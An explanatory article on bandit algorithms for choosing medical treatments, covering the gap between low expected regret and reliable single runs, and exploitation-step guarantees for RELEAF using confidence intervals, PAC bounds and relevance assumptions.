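# High-confidence guarantees that an online learner will not choose worse treatments

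## Why is a good average not enough when the actions are treatments?

An online learner is an algorithm that chooses an action for each case as it arrives, observes the outcome, and uses what it has observed to make better choices later. The problem it faces is called a bandit problem, after a gambler who can find out how well each slot machine pays only by playing it. Most of the theory concerns how much reward a learner must lose on average before it identifies the best action. A high-confidence guarantee instead keeps the chance of a specified mistake below a small probability that the user sets in advance. In 2014 Cem Tekin and Mihaela van der Schaar, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved such a guarantee with health care in mind, for an algorithm named ORL-CF, in *Discovering, Learning and Exploiting Relevance*. They proved another for its successor in *RELEAF*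 (2015).

### Two drugs

Suppose a hospital has two drugs for one disease. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and drug B cures 50 per cent, but nobody there knows this. Patients arrive one at a time, the learner picks a drug for each, and the staff record whether it worked. They never find out what the other drug would have done for the same patient.

The reward is 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure, and its expected value is 0.6 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B. The gap between the drugs, usually written Δ, is 0.1. Drug B is a suboptimal action because its expected reward is lower than the best available.

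The context is what the staff know about a patient before they choose a drug. Tekin and van der Schaar mention age, weight, blood tests, scans and medical history. Which drug is suboptimal can depend on the context. For example, half of the patients might be under sixty, with cure rates of 0.7 for drug A and 0.4 for drug B, while the older half have rates of 0.5 and 0.6. The overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.5, but drug A is the worse choice for every older patient. A learner that takes the context into account is solving a contextual bandit problem. For now, we assume that all patients are alike.

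The learner has to try both drugs, and early results can mislead. After five patients on each drug, there is about a one in four chance that B has cured more than A. After a hundred on each, the chance is still around 7 per cent. So a sensible learner spends some steps on exploration, picking a drug to learn about it, and the rest on exploitation, picking the drug it estimates to be best. Every patient who receives drug B, for either reason, adds 0.1 to the regret, which is the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Tossing a coin for each of 1,000 patients puts about 500 of them on drug B, which gives a regret of about 50 lost cures.

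### One hospital, one run

Researchers usually judge a learner by its expected regret, which is the mean regret if the whole run of 1,000 patients were repeated many times with new random outcomes each time. A proof that expected regret stays below some figure is a statement about that mean.

Suppose one learner gives drug B to 100 patients in every run, while another gives it to 20 patients in 90% of runs and to 820 in the other 10%. Both have an expected regret of 10 (for the second learner, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82). But the hospital gets only one run, and with the second learner there is a one-in-ten chance that most of its patients will receive the worse drug.

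This problem does not appear to be limited to contrived examples. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, compared several rules for allocating patients by simulating a 148-patient trial 10,000 times, with success rates of 0.3 for the old treatment and 0.5 for the new one. The "current belief" rule, which always gives the treatment that looks best so far, averaged 67.8 successes per trial, against 59.2 for coin-tossing and an expected 74 if every patient had received the better treatment. Its expected regret was therefore about 6, against 15 for coin-tossing. Yet in 17 per cent of the simulated trials, the current-belief rule stopped giving the better treatment altogether. If that happens at the very start of a trial, the expected total is about 44 successes, roughly 15 fewer than with coin-tossing.

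At least one real trial ran this kind of risk. In 1985 doctors in Michigan tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, on newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the trial as using a randomised play-the-winner design, in which chance decided each infant's treatment but the odds shifted towards the treatment that had succeeded more. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) simulated 10,000 trials using the play-the-winner rule, and in 114 of them, just over 1 per cent, the rule assigned more infants to conventional care than to ECMO. The low rate would not help the families in one of those trials.

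Better algorithms reduce the danger, but there is a limit to how far low regret and predictable allocation go together. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define instability as the standard deviation, from run to run, of the number of patients on a treatment, taking whichever treatment varies most. For T patients, they prove that in the worst case

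$$\text{regret} \times \text{instability} \;\geq\; C\,T^{3/2},$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on T or on the number of treatments. The proof covers every algorithm whose worst-case regret is at most one sixteenth of the largest possible. Some such limit is needed, because a rule that simply alternates between two treatments has no instability at all, at the price of half the largest possible regret. For a fixed number of treatments, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can reach grows like √T. Divide, and the instability must then grow like T itself. An algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret will, on some problems, have swings that amount to a fixed share of all the patients.

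Thompson sampling, a popular rule from 1933, chooses each treatment with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, point out that it favours the better treatment on average but may raise the probability of allocating patients to the inferior one, compared with equal randomisation, particularly when the treatments differ little. According to Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, very bad runs usually occur because the best action performs poorly in its first few uses and the algorithm then rarely chooses it again.

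Regret also adds up losses across patients, and a sum can mislead just as a mean over runs can. A regret of 10 across 1,000 patients may mean that each received a treatment worse by 0.01, or that twenty received one worse by 0.5. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects to the arithmetic mean on this ground and replaces it with the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of all T patients' expected rewards. Two patients with chances of success of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same arithmetic mean as two patients with 0.5 each, but a geometric mean of 0.3 instead of 0.5. This standard is severe, because one patient on a treatment with no chance of success brings the whole score to zero, and Ghosh has to assume that every treatment has at least some minimum expected reward. Ghosh also objects to averaging over runs, because the patients in a clinical trial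 go through a single, irreversible sequence of decisions. This second objection does not depend on the minimum-reward assumption.

### Why medicine asks for more

A good average is enough for a news website choosing headlines, because a dull headline does the reader no lasting harm and the company can win back a lost click later. In a hospital, the loss may be a death, which no later success undoes. The patient who is harmed is also not the one who gains from what the learner finds out. If patient 40 dies on drug B and the learner's estimates improve as a result, patient 41 benefits.

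One can still defend the average. A patient who did not know whether she would arrive fortieth or nine-hundredth would want the learner with the lowest expected regret, since it gives her the best chance of a cure. I know of no good objection to this limited argument, and nobody proposes to ignore expected regret.

But the argument applies equally to the steady learner and the erratic one, because their expected regret is the same. A hospital board choosing between them needs a figure besides the average.

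The board also needs that figure beforehand, because someone has to approve the system, tell patients what they are consenting to, and answer for it if things go wrong. It is easier to hold that person to a bound of 1 per cent on the probability of a specified mistake than to a claim that the loss will be small on average, since almost any single run is compatible with a small average loss. If the mistake then happens, either the hospital has been very unlucky or one of the assumptions behind the bound was false, so the staff know to investigate.

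### Whom do a trial's error rates protect?

Clinical trials already use figures of this kind. Before a trial starts, its statisticians fix the type I error rate, the probability of declaring a difference between treatments when there is none. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the usual limit in confirmatory trials is 0.05 or 0.025. The statisticians also choose the power, the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size, and recruit enough patients to reach both targets. The simulation by Villar and colleagues used 148 patients because, with coin-tossing, that number gives a power of at least 80 per cent at a type I error rate of 5 per cent.

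Both error rates concern the verdict at the end of the trial, so they mainly protect the patients whom doctors will treat afterwards. They put no limit on how many participants receive the worse treatment. With two treatments and equal randomisation, half of them do, by design. Letting the allocation follow the results would help these people, but it has a price, which the simulation makes visible:

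| Allocation rule | Patients on the better treatment | Successes among 148 patients | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing | 50.1% | 59.2 | 0.81 |
| Thompson sampling | 68.5% | 64.9 | 0.80 |
| Gittins index | 86.2% | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| Current belief | 78.2% | 67.8 | 0.23 |

The Gittins index, which John Gittins and D. M. Jones introduced in 1974, scores each treatment by its record so far plus a bonus for what remains to be learned about it. In the version that Villar and colleagues tabulate, a treatment with one success in two patients scores 0.784 and a treatment with three successes in six scores 0.695, although both have worked half the time. In the simulated trial, this rule came within four successes of the ceiling, but it left an average of only 19 patients on the old treatment, too few to compare the two success rates well. The estimates are also less reliable, because a treatment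 that does badly at first by chance receives no further patients and its recorded success rate stays low. Thompson sampling seems to strike a better balance, though its type I error rate rose to 6.6 per cent.

Whether eleven extra successes now justify a power of 0.36 instead of 0.81 depends on how many patients are still to come. Suppose a trial that misses the difference leaves all later patients on the old treatment. The Gittins trial's probability of missing it is 0.445 higher, and a miss lowers each later patient's chance of success by 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.089 successes per later patient. With more than about 124 later patients, the coin-tossing trial is expected to produce more successes overall. A common disease has far more later patients than that, but a rare one may not, and Villar and colleagues expect less controversy about putting the patients inside the trial first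 when the disease is rare.

Robertson and colleagues quote Don Berry, a leading advocate of adaptive trials, who observed that not everyone agrees that a trial should aim to treat both patients in the trial and those outside it effectively. They find it odd that researchers report patient benefit less often than statistical performance, since patient benefit is a common reason for adapting the allocation.

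The two aims sometimes conflict less sharply. In a simulated trial with three new treatments, a control and 423 patients, Villar and colleagues assigned one patient in four to the control and used the Gittins index to allocate the rest. Power was 0.93, compared with 0.81 under equal randomisation, and successes rose from 148 to 182. The unmodified index produced 198 successes, but with a power of 0.43.

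An online learner that stays in use never reaches a final verdict to apply to a separate population of later patients. Its exploration steps serve as the clinical trial, and its exploitation steps serve as the medical practice that would follow. An error guarantee for such a learner should therefore limit the mistakes it makes while exploiting. Tekin and van der Schaar gave a guarantee of this kind, calling it "very important, perhaps vital" for fields such as health care. In simplified form, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner will never pick a suboptimal treatment in an exploitation step. The user chooses the failure probability δ in advance.

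## How can a learner guarantee that it no longer picks worse treatments?

If two drugs differ by one cure in a thousand, no affordable amount of data will show which is better, so no learner can promise to avoid the worse one altogether. A workable guarantee has to allow a small shortfall, the tolerance ε. It then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every exploitation step picks an action whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Write μ*ₜ for the best expected reward available to patient t, and μₜ(aₜ) for the expected reward of the action aₜ that the learner picks. The promise is

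$$\Pr\big(\mu^*_t-\mu_t(a_t)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every exploitation step } t\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

Tekin and van der Schaar state a theorem of this form for RELEAF. In their introduction, they word it more simply and leave out the ε, so they claim more than they prove.

### One probability for the whole run

In the formula, "for every exploitation step" is inside the probability. Moving it outside would give a much weaker guarantee, that each decision separately has at most a δ chance of being wrong.

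If the hospital makes 10,000 exploitation decisions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of error, it should expect 500 errors. The actual number will almost always lie between 450 and 550, and an error-free run is practically impossible. If δ = 0.05 is instead the limit on the chance that a run contains any error, at least 95 runs in 100 will be error-free on average. The other five may contain up to 10,000 errors each, so the expected number per run can still be as high as 500.

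The whole-run guarantee includes the weaker guarantee for each decision: if a run has at most a 5 per cent chance of containing any error, then each decision in it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. It still allows a few runs to go badly, as they did with the erratic learner, but so does the weaker guarantee. To get the whole-run guarantee for 10,000 decisions by bounding the chance of error in each one and adding up the bounds, the hospital would need an error rate of 0.000005 per decision.

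How bad a failed run gets depends on the learner. A learner that tests two drugs, settles on the worse one and never tests again will give it to every later patient. RELEAF keeps testing. In the proof, the chance that its estimates mislead it at step t is at most 2δ/t⁴. RELEAF cannot exploit before the third step, and from then on these bounds add up to about 0.04δ. This sum bounds the expected number of bad exploitation decisions in the whole run. For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.002 decisions, whereas the guarantee alone would allow 500.

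### Who falls outside the promise?

RELEAF labels each step as exploration or exploitation before it picks an action, so staff could tell a patient which kind of step hers is. If any action has too few recorded trials for patients like the present one, the algorithm explores, choosing at random among the actions that fall short. Otherwise it exploits. The guarantee does not cover patients treated in exploration steps. These steps become rare but never end, because the required number of trials rises with the logarithm of the number of patients so far.

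Because of this exemption, a learner that explores forever and never exploits satisfies the guarantee perfectly. The guarantee is therefore useful only together with a limit on the number of exploration steps. Tekin and van der Schaar describe a similar problem with RELEAF. One of its settings can make the total loss in exploitation steps grow as slowly as the user likes, but they point out that this happens partly because the algorithm then exploits less often. If the setting is below a certain value, the algorithm does not exploit at all.

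The tolerance ε also permits lasting harm. Suppose drug A cures 60 per cent of patients, drug B cures 51 per cent, and ε is 0.1. A learner could give drug B to every patient from now on and still meet its guarantee, even though drug A would cure 900 more of every 10,000 patients.

The paper also seems to misstate RELEAF's tolerance. The algorithm pools patients with similar test results, and Tekin and van der Schaar use the chosen ε to set how similar the patients must be. Their proof shows that the relevant estimates lie within ε of the truth, but a choice between two such estimates can lose more than ε. Their general theorem on exploitation steps, applied to the same groups, guarantees only that the loss is at most 32ε/3, nearly eleven times the stated figure. A hospital that wants a tolerance of 0.1 can enter about 0.009 instead and accept more exploration.

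Finally, the guarantee concerns expected reward, so the learner makes no mistake by giving drug A to 10,000 patients, even though about 4,000 of them will not recover.

### A fixed number of trials

The simplest way to meet the guarantee is to give each drug to the same number of patients, n, and then use the drug with the higher recorded cure rate for every later patient. We again assume that all patients are alike. Whether this meets the guarantee depends on how large n is.

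Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with average μ̂ and expected value μ,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge w\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nw^2}.$$

The right choice for w is ε/2. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the learner overestimates the action that looks best by at most ε/2 and underestimates the action that is best by at most ε/2, so the first is at most ε worse than the second.

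With K actions there are K estimates that could go wrong. By the union bound, which says that the probability of any of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, the chance that at least one estimate is off by ε/2 or more is at most 2K·exp(−nε²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}\quad\text{trials per action.}$$

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, call this the naive algorithm and prove that it works. (Their pseudocode asks for twice as many trials as their proof needs.) For two drugs, the formula gives these numbers of patients per drug:

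| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 220 | 415 | 761 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 1,659 | 3,041 |
| 0.05 | 3,506 | 6,636 | 12,162 |
| 0.01 | 87,641 | 165,881 | 304,037 |

The required number of patients, n, grows slowly as the failure probability δ shrinks. Cutting δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 less than doubles n, and cutting it from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million multiplies n by about three and a half. Shrinking ε has a much larger effect, since halving it multiplies n by four. A hospital that worries about the guarantee failing can therefore make δ very small without much thought, but it should think hard about how large a difference between treatments matters to it.

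The formula is also conservative, requiring more patients than necessary. Suppose the true cure rates are 0.6 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B. After 877 patients on each drug, the chance that drug B has the better record is about 1 in 100,000, far below the permitted 1 in 20. About 135 patients per drug would be enough to reduce that chance to 1 in 20. Most of the excess comes from bounding the two estimates separately. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the drugs, 300 patients per drug are enough. The rest comes from not knowing the cure rates beforehand and from using an inequality that holds for every kind of outcome between 0 and 1.

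However, the factor 1/ε² is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials in total. The naive algorithm exceeds this order only because its logarithm also contains K. Even-Dar and colleagues remove that extra K with a method called median elimination, which tries all the remaining actions, discards the half with the lower averages and repeats until one is left. In practice, though, median elimination needs more patients. With two drugs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the published version needs 30,640 patients per drug, while the naive algorithm needs 877. The naive algorithm needs fewer patients for any number of treatments that a hospital could conceivably have.

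### Why can't the staff just look at the results as they come in?

Suppose drug A cures 80 per cent of patients and drug B only 30 per cent. The fixed plan still gives drug B to 877 people. The staff would notice the difference after a few dozen patients and would reasonably want to stop.

The calculation above does not cover a learner that stops when the results look convincing. A 95 per cent confidence interval misses the true value 5 per cent of the time if it is computed once, after a number of patients fixed in advance. A learner that recomputes it after every batch of patients has several chances to be misled. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14 per cent, and with ten it is about 19 per cent. As the number of looks grows without limit, that chance approaches 100 per cent. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm,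 a theorem about how far a running average strays from the true mean. After n patients the error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, but it exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) identifies this weakness in several well-known learning algorithms. Their confidence bounds hold for a limited number of rounds and would eventually fail if the algorithms kept learning. RELEAF avoids the problem differently, by deciding whether to explore or exploit according to how many trials it has recorded, regardless of their outcomes, so a lucky streak cannot end exploration early.

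For a learner that does react to results, we need intervals that contain the true values at all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call these time-uniform. One can build them with another union bound, this time over the looks. Even-Dar and colleagues give the look after t trials of each action a share of δ proportional to 1/t². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to a finite number (about 1.64), infinitely many looks can share a finite δ. Their interval extends on either side of the average by

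$$\alpha_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(cKt^2/\delta)}{t}},$$

where c is a constant slightly above 4.

*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) obtains narrower intervals with an argument that can be pictured as gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each patient's outcome at odds that match the drug's true cure rate. No betting system gives her an advantage, so her expected fortune is at most one dollar whenever she decides to stop. Her probability of ever reaching 1/δ dollars is therefore at most δ. If it were higher, she could stop on reaching that amount and come out ahead on average.

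Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues construct a quantity from the data that behaves like this fortune and exceeds 1/δ exactly when the interval misses the true value. The gambling argument applies at any stopping time, including the first moment the interval misses, so the chance that it ever misses is at most δ, without dividing δ among the looks.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting interval after N trials of an action has a half-width of

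$$c_N=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+N}{N^2}\left(1+2\ln\frac{K\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

This covers all K actions together and stays valid when the learner uses past results to choose the next action. With two drugs, δ = 0.05 and 877 patients on each drug, the half-width is 0.066. It would be 0.050 for an interval designed for a single planned look, and the formula of Even-Dar and colleagues gives 0.146. Allowing looks at any time therefore makes the interval about a third wider. The learner needs 1,576 patients per drug to reduce the half-width to 0.050.

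A time-uniform interval has to be somewhat wider than an interval for a single fixed sample size, because the law of the iterated logarithm rules out any time-uniform interval that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n). Dann and colleagues use intervals that shrink at this rate. The ln ln n term grows very slowly and is only 2.6 for a million patients.

### Dropping a treatment early

Time-uniform intervals let a learner safely act on a large difference as soon as it appears. In the method that Even-Dar and colleagues call successive elimination, the learner tries every remaining action once per round. It then permanently drops any action whose interval lies entirely below another's, and repeats this until one action is left.

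As long as the intervals are valid, the learner cannot drop the best action by mistake. The top of the best action's interval is at least as high as its true expected reward, which is at least as high as any other action's true expected reward, which is at least as high as the bottom of that other action's interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are valid at all times, so a single δ covers the whole run.

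The method eliminates a treatment with gap Δ after on the order of ln(K/(δΔ))/Δ² trials. It therefore drops very bad treatments quickly and uses most of its trials on those close to the best. If two treatments are exactly equal, the method may never finish, so Even-Dar and colleagues also describe a version with a tolerance, which stops once each remaining treatment has had enough trials for an accurate estimate.

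A learner with a tolerance can often begin exploiting sooner than that. It takes the highest upper end among the rivals and subtracts the lower end of the leading action's interval. The result is the most that the leader could be worse than any of them, if the intervals hold. Once this figure is ε or less, exploitation is safe. (Even-Dar and colleagues use a related stopping rule for problems in which each action also changes the situation that follows, as a drug may change a patient's condition.) For two drugs, δ = 0.05 and the intervals of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the numbers of patients per drug come out as follows:

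| Observed difference in cure rate | Before the learner exploits with ε = 0.1 | Before the learner drops the worse drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,576 | never |
| 0.1 | 358 | 1,576 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 358 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 150 |

These figures assume that the observed difference stays constant, but in practice it fluctuates. The fixed plan takes 877 patients per drug in every row, and the flexible learner needs more than that only when the two drugs look almost equally good. The extra exploration then probably does little harm, because patients who receive the worse drug are only slightly worse off.

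A hospital may also know something about how cure rates are related. For example, results on one dose of a compound are informative about another dose. In *A Novel Confidence-Based Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Tirinzoni, Lazaric and Restelli (2020) start with a list of possible scenarios, each with a full set of expected rewards, and eliminate those that the data contradict. Their algorithm stops using an action when it is no longer the best one in any remaining scenario. The number of trials needed to tell two scenarios apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their expected rewards for the action tested. If two scenarios differ by 0.4 in drug C's cure rate but by only 0.2 in drug B's, testing drug C takes a quarter as many patients, even when the open question is whether to use drug B. The method requires the true scenario to be on the list. Otherwise,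 the learner may discard the best drug with high confidence.

### Best-arm identification and learners that can decline to answer

Several other guarantees use the same ingredients, and it is easy to confuse them with this one.

In best-arm identification, the learner runs its trials, names one action that is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and stops. Even-Dar and colleagues define their goal this way and include an upper limit on the number of trials, which rules out a learner that never names an action. When all patients are alike, a hospital can turn any such method into a learner that keeps the exploitation promise by using the named drug from then on. The fixed plan and successive elimination both work this way.

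The two notions are no longer equivalent once patients differ, because there may be no single best drug. They also differ for a learner like RELEAF, which returns to exploration from time to time. Best-arm identification counts the trials but doesn't measure the harm to the people in them. Even-Dar and colleagues say that their methods are not comparable with those that balance exploration against exploitation.

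Lihong Li, Michael Littman, Thomas Walsh and Alexander Strehl introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner must either predict a number, such as a drug's cure rate for the present patient, or answer "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes must be within a set tolerance of the truth, and the number of times it declines must stay below a limit. Tekin and van der Schaar mention KWIK learning among the work that offers a similar guarantee. Declining corresponds to exploring, and predicting corresponds to exploiting.

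KWIK is stricter in one respect, because a learner can choose well without predicting accurately. If one drug cures 90 per cent of patients and another 10 per cent, very rough estimates are enough to pick the better one. Another difference is that a system that only makes predictions can answer "I don't know" and leave the decision to a doctor, whereas an exploring learner has to give somebody the uncertain drug, because it has no other way to find out how well the drug works.

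### Counting mistakes at every tolerance

Dann and colleagues start from the problem that a learner with a fixed tolerance may forever choose actions that fall short of the best by half that tolerance. Many algorithms do something like this by design, because they stop learning once they find an action that is good enough. The same problem applies to the exploitation guarantee.

Their alternative is a stronger version of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Their learner follows a plan of several actions in each episode, as in a course of treatment, but the idea is the same when each patient needs only one decision. Let N_ε be the number of patients, over an unlimited run, who receive a treatment more than ε below the best. Under an ordinary PAC guarantee, ε is fixed in advance, and there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that N_ε stays within a limit that depends on ε and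 δ but does not grow with the length of the run. Under a uniform-PAC guarantee, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that N_ε stays within its limit for every ε at the same time.

Suppose the limit is 10/ε². Then at most 250 patients receive a treatment that is worse by more than 0.2, at most 1,000 receive one worse by more than 0.1, and at most 100,000 receive one worse by more than 0.01. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for every ε at once, so the learner's choices converge to the best treatment and the permanent shortfall disappears. Dann and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their algorithm UBEV.

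A uniform-PAC guarantee counts mistakes on every patient, including those on whom the learner is experimenting, but it does not identify which patients the mistakes will affect or when. The thousandth mistake may happen in the tenth year. The exploitation promise labels each step as exploration or exploitation, so the staff know that a patient in an exploitation step will not get a clearly worse drug, except with the stated failure probability, and that a patient in an exploration step might.

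Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, for every pair of drugs, have both a finite PAC limit for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of patients. To keep expected regret under control, a learner has to keep trying both drugs forever, because otherwise it might permanently abandon the better one. But to keep the number of mistakes finite, it has to stop trying the worse drug at some point. The fixed plan stops, which leaves a small probability that it is wrong about every later patient. RELEAF never stops exploring, so it has no finite limit on mistakes if one drug is clearly worse. It can still keep the exploitation promise because that promise does not count exploration steps.

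### A figure for each patient

A hospital can also use time-uniform intervals to bound how much the current patient stands to lose, whichever kind of step she is in. Before each decision, the learner can use its current intervals to report the largest amount by which the chosen drug could fall short of the best one. Researchers call this bound a policy certificate. Because the intervals are valid at all times simultaneously, a single failure probability covers every certificate in the run.

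Suppose δ is 0.05 and 500 patients have taken each drug, with drug A curing 60 per cent of them and drug B 50 per cent. Each interval then extends 0.086 on either side of the observed cure rate. Drug B's cure rate could be as high as 0.586 and drug A's as low as 0.514, so a patient who receives drug A loses at most about 0.07 in her chance of a cure. If the learner assigns her to drug B to explore, the certificate is 0.27. The staff would see that figure before she took the drug and could decide whether the possible loss was too large.

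## How does the guarantee extend to patients who differ?

When all patients are alike, every trial of a drug is evidence about how it will work in later patients. But if patients differ, curing a young patient may be weak evidence that the drug will work in an old one. The hospital then needs records of patients similar to the one it is treating, and it may have very few.

Suppose the staff record nine variables for each patient and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. If they cut every range into eight equal parts and pool only patients who match on all nine, they get 8⁹ groups, about 134 million. The fixed plan needs 877 patients per drug for a tolerance of 0.1, so running it separately in every group would take about 235 billion patients. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. The hospital has to assume something about how patients resemble one another, because no cleverer way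 of counting trials removes the problem.

### Similar patients and relevant variables

Tekin and van der Schaar make two assumptions. The first is that similar patients have similar prospects. For any drug a and any two patients with contexts x and x′, the expected rewards satisfy

$$|\mu(a,x)-\mu(a,x')|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

where the double bars stand for the distance between the two contexts. The number L, known as the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast expected reward can change, and the learner has to know it. If L is 1 and the age scale covers a hundred years, then ten years of age can change a drug's chance of a cure by at most 0.1.

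The second assumption, relevance, is that each drug's effect depends on only a few of the recorded variables. The learner is not given the list, which may differ from drug to drug. In Tekin and van der Schaar's example, surgery may be dangerous for patients with clotting problems, while drugs that need close monitoring may be unsuitable for patients without a committed carer. The hospital therefore cannot discard variables at the start, because one that is irrelevant to one treatment might matter for another.

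ORL-CF works only when each drug has a single relevant variable. RELEAF allows several, but works the same way as ORL-CF when there is only one, so we begin with that case.

The relevance assumption has some support in medicine, though the single-variable version has less. According to *Exploiting Relevance for Online Decision-Making in High-Dimensions* (Turğay, Bulucu and Tekin, 2019), data on type 1 diabetes suggest that a patient's later blood glucose depends on the insulin dose, the glucose level beforehand and the carbohydrates eaten, while other measurements have negligible effects. The dose is the treatment, so two relevant variables remain. Tekin and van der Schaar argue that the single-variable version is still a good approximation when one variable has a much larger effect than the rest.

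Neither assumption restricts the order in which patients arrive. All the elderly patients may come in winter, or a thousand similar patients may arrive before the first unusual one.

### Why look at pairs of variables?

Even if each drug's effect depends on only one variable, keeping a separate record for each variable may not be enough for the learner to choose the best drug. The learner would store drug B's cure rate by age, its cure rate by blood pressure, and so on. When a patient arrives, it would look up every drug under every variable and choose the drug with the highest cure rate it finds. Tekin and van der Schaar call this method Greedy-RELEAF and construct a case in which it keeps failing however much data it collects.

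In a medical version of their case, drug A cures half of all patients. Drug B cures everyone who has a certain genetic marker and nobody who lacks it, and 80 per cent of patients have the marker. The hospital also records age, but all the patients are the same age. When a patient without the marker arrives, drug B has cured nobody with her marker status but 80 per cent of patients her age. The greedy learner takes the higher figure, compares it with 50 per cent for drug A, and gives her drug B, which cannot help her.

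The same thing happens to one patient in five, and each loses half a cure on average. The learner therefore loses 0.1 per patient for as long as it runs. More data only make it surer of the 80 per cent, which is a perfectly accurate figure about the wrong group. (The published proof assumes at one point that patients without the marker make up more than half of arrivals, although the example puts them at a fifth. The loss grows in proportion to the number of patients either way.)

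Pairs of variables expose the error. Add blood pressure as a third variable, unrelated to the other two, and look at drug B's record among people who match the new patient on two variables at a time:

| Variables on which they match her | Drug B's cure rate |
|---|---|
| Marker and age | 0 |
| Marker and blood pressure | 0 |
| Age and blood pressure | 0.8 |

The two pairs that contain the marker have the same cure rate. The two that contain age have different rates, 0 and 0.8, and the two that contain blood pressure also differ. We should expect this if only the marker matters, because once it is fixed, the choice of a second variable does not affect the cure rate. A learner can therefore find the relevant variable by looking for one whose pairs all have the same rate.

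Matching on pairs also requires far fewer cells than full matching. Nine variables form 36 pairs, and with eight intervals per variable each pair has 64 cells, for a total of 2,304 instead of 134 million. Each patient falls into one cell per pair, so a single trial adds to 36 records.

### From a patient's record to a choice of drug

RELEAF starts by treating each variable's whole range as one interval. It counts the patients who fall into each interval and cuts the interval in half once the count reaches 2^(ρl). Here l, the interval's level, is the number of halvings that produced it, and ρ is a setting that balances losses in exploration against losses in exploitation. An interval of level l has length s = 2⁻ˡ. Intervals therefore become shorter around common values than around rare ones. Each half starts with an empty record, so trials from before the split no longer count for patients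 in that range.

When patient t arrives, the learner finds the interval she belongs to on each variable, and hence her cell for each pair. In every one of these cells, each drug must have at least

$$\frac{2\ln(t\,|A|\,D/\delta)}{(Ls)^2}$$

recorded trials, where |A| is the number of drugs, D is the number of variables, and s is the length of the shorter of the cell's two intervals. If any drug falls short in any cell, RELEAF explores with one of those drugs and adds the outcome to all the patient's cells.

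For the thousandth patient, with two drugs, nine variables, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each drug needs 410 trials in each of her cells if her intervals have length 1/4, and 1,638 if they have length 1/8.

The form of the threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Within an interval of length s, patients' expected rewards can differ by as much as Ls, so estimating their average much more accurately would help little. With the required number of trials, the chance that random variation shifts an average by more than Ls is at most 2(δ/(t|A|D))⁴.

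If every drug has enough trials in every cell, RELEAF exploits. For each drug, it tests each variable by comparing the drug's average rewards across all the pairs that contain that variable. The variable passes if no two averages differ by more than 3Ls, where s is the length of the patient's interval on that variable. RELEAF picks the passing variable whose averages differ least, or a random variable if none passes. It then combines that variable's pairs into one estimate for the drug, weighting each pair by its number of trials. The patient gets the drug with the highest estimate.

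In the marker example with L = 1, the test rejects age and blood pressure when their intervals have length 1/4 or less, because it then allows a difference of at most 0.75 and the observed difference is 0.8. With intervals of length 1/2, the test allows a difference of 1.5. Two cure rates can differ by at most 1, so every variable passes.

RELEAF does not record what happens to patients in exploitation steps. Tekin and van der Schaar were considering settings where observing an outcome costs money, and they show that RELEAF can do without these observations. A hospital that follows up all its patients anyway would leave most of its data unused. But the omission also simplifies the proof.

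### The proof of the guarantee

For a given drug, suppose the present patient falls in an interval of length s on the relevant variable. Every patient in that interval has an expected reward within Ls/2 of the value at the midpoint. Random variation adds an error of at most Ls, except with the small probability just given. So every pair that contains the relevant variable has an average within 3Ls/2 of the midpoint value, and any two such averages differ by at most 3Ls. The test allows differences of up to 3Ls, so the relevant variable passes.

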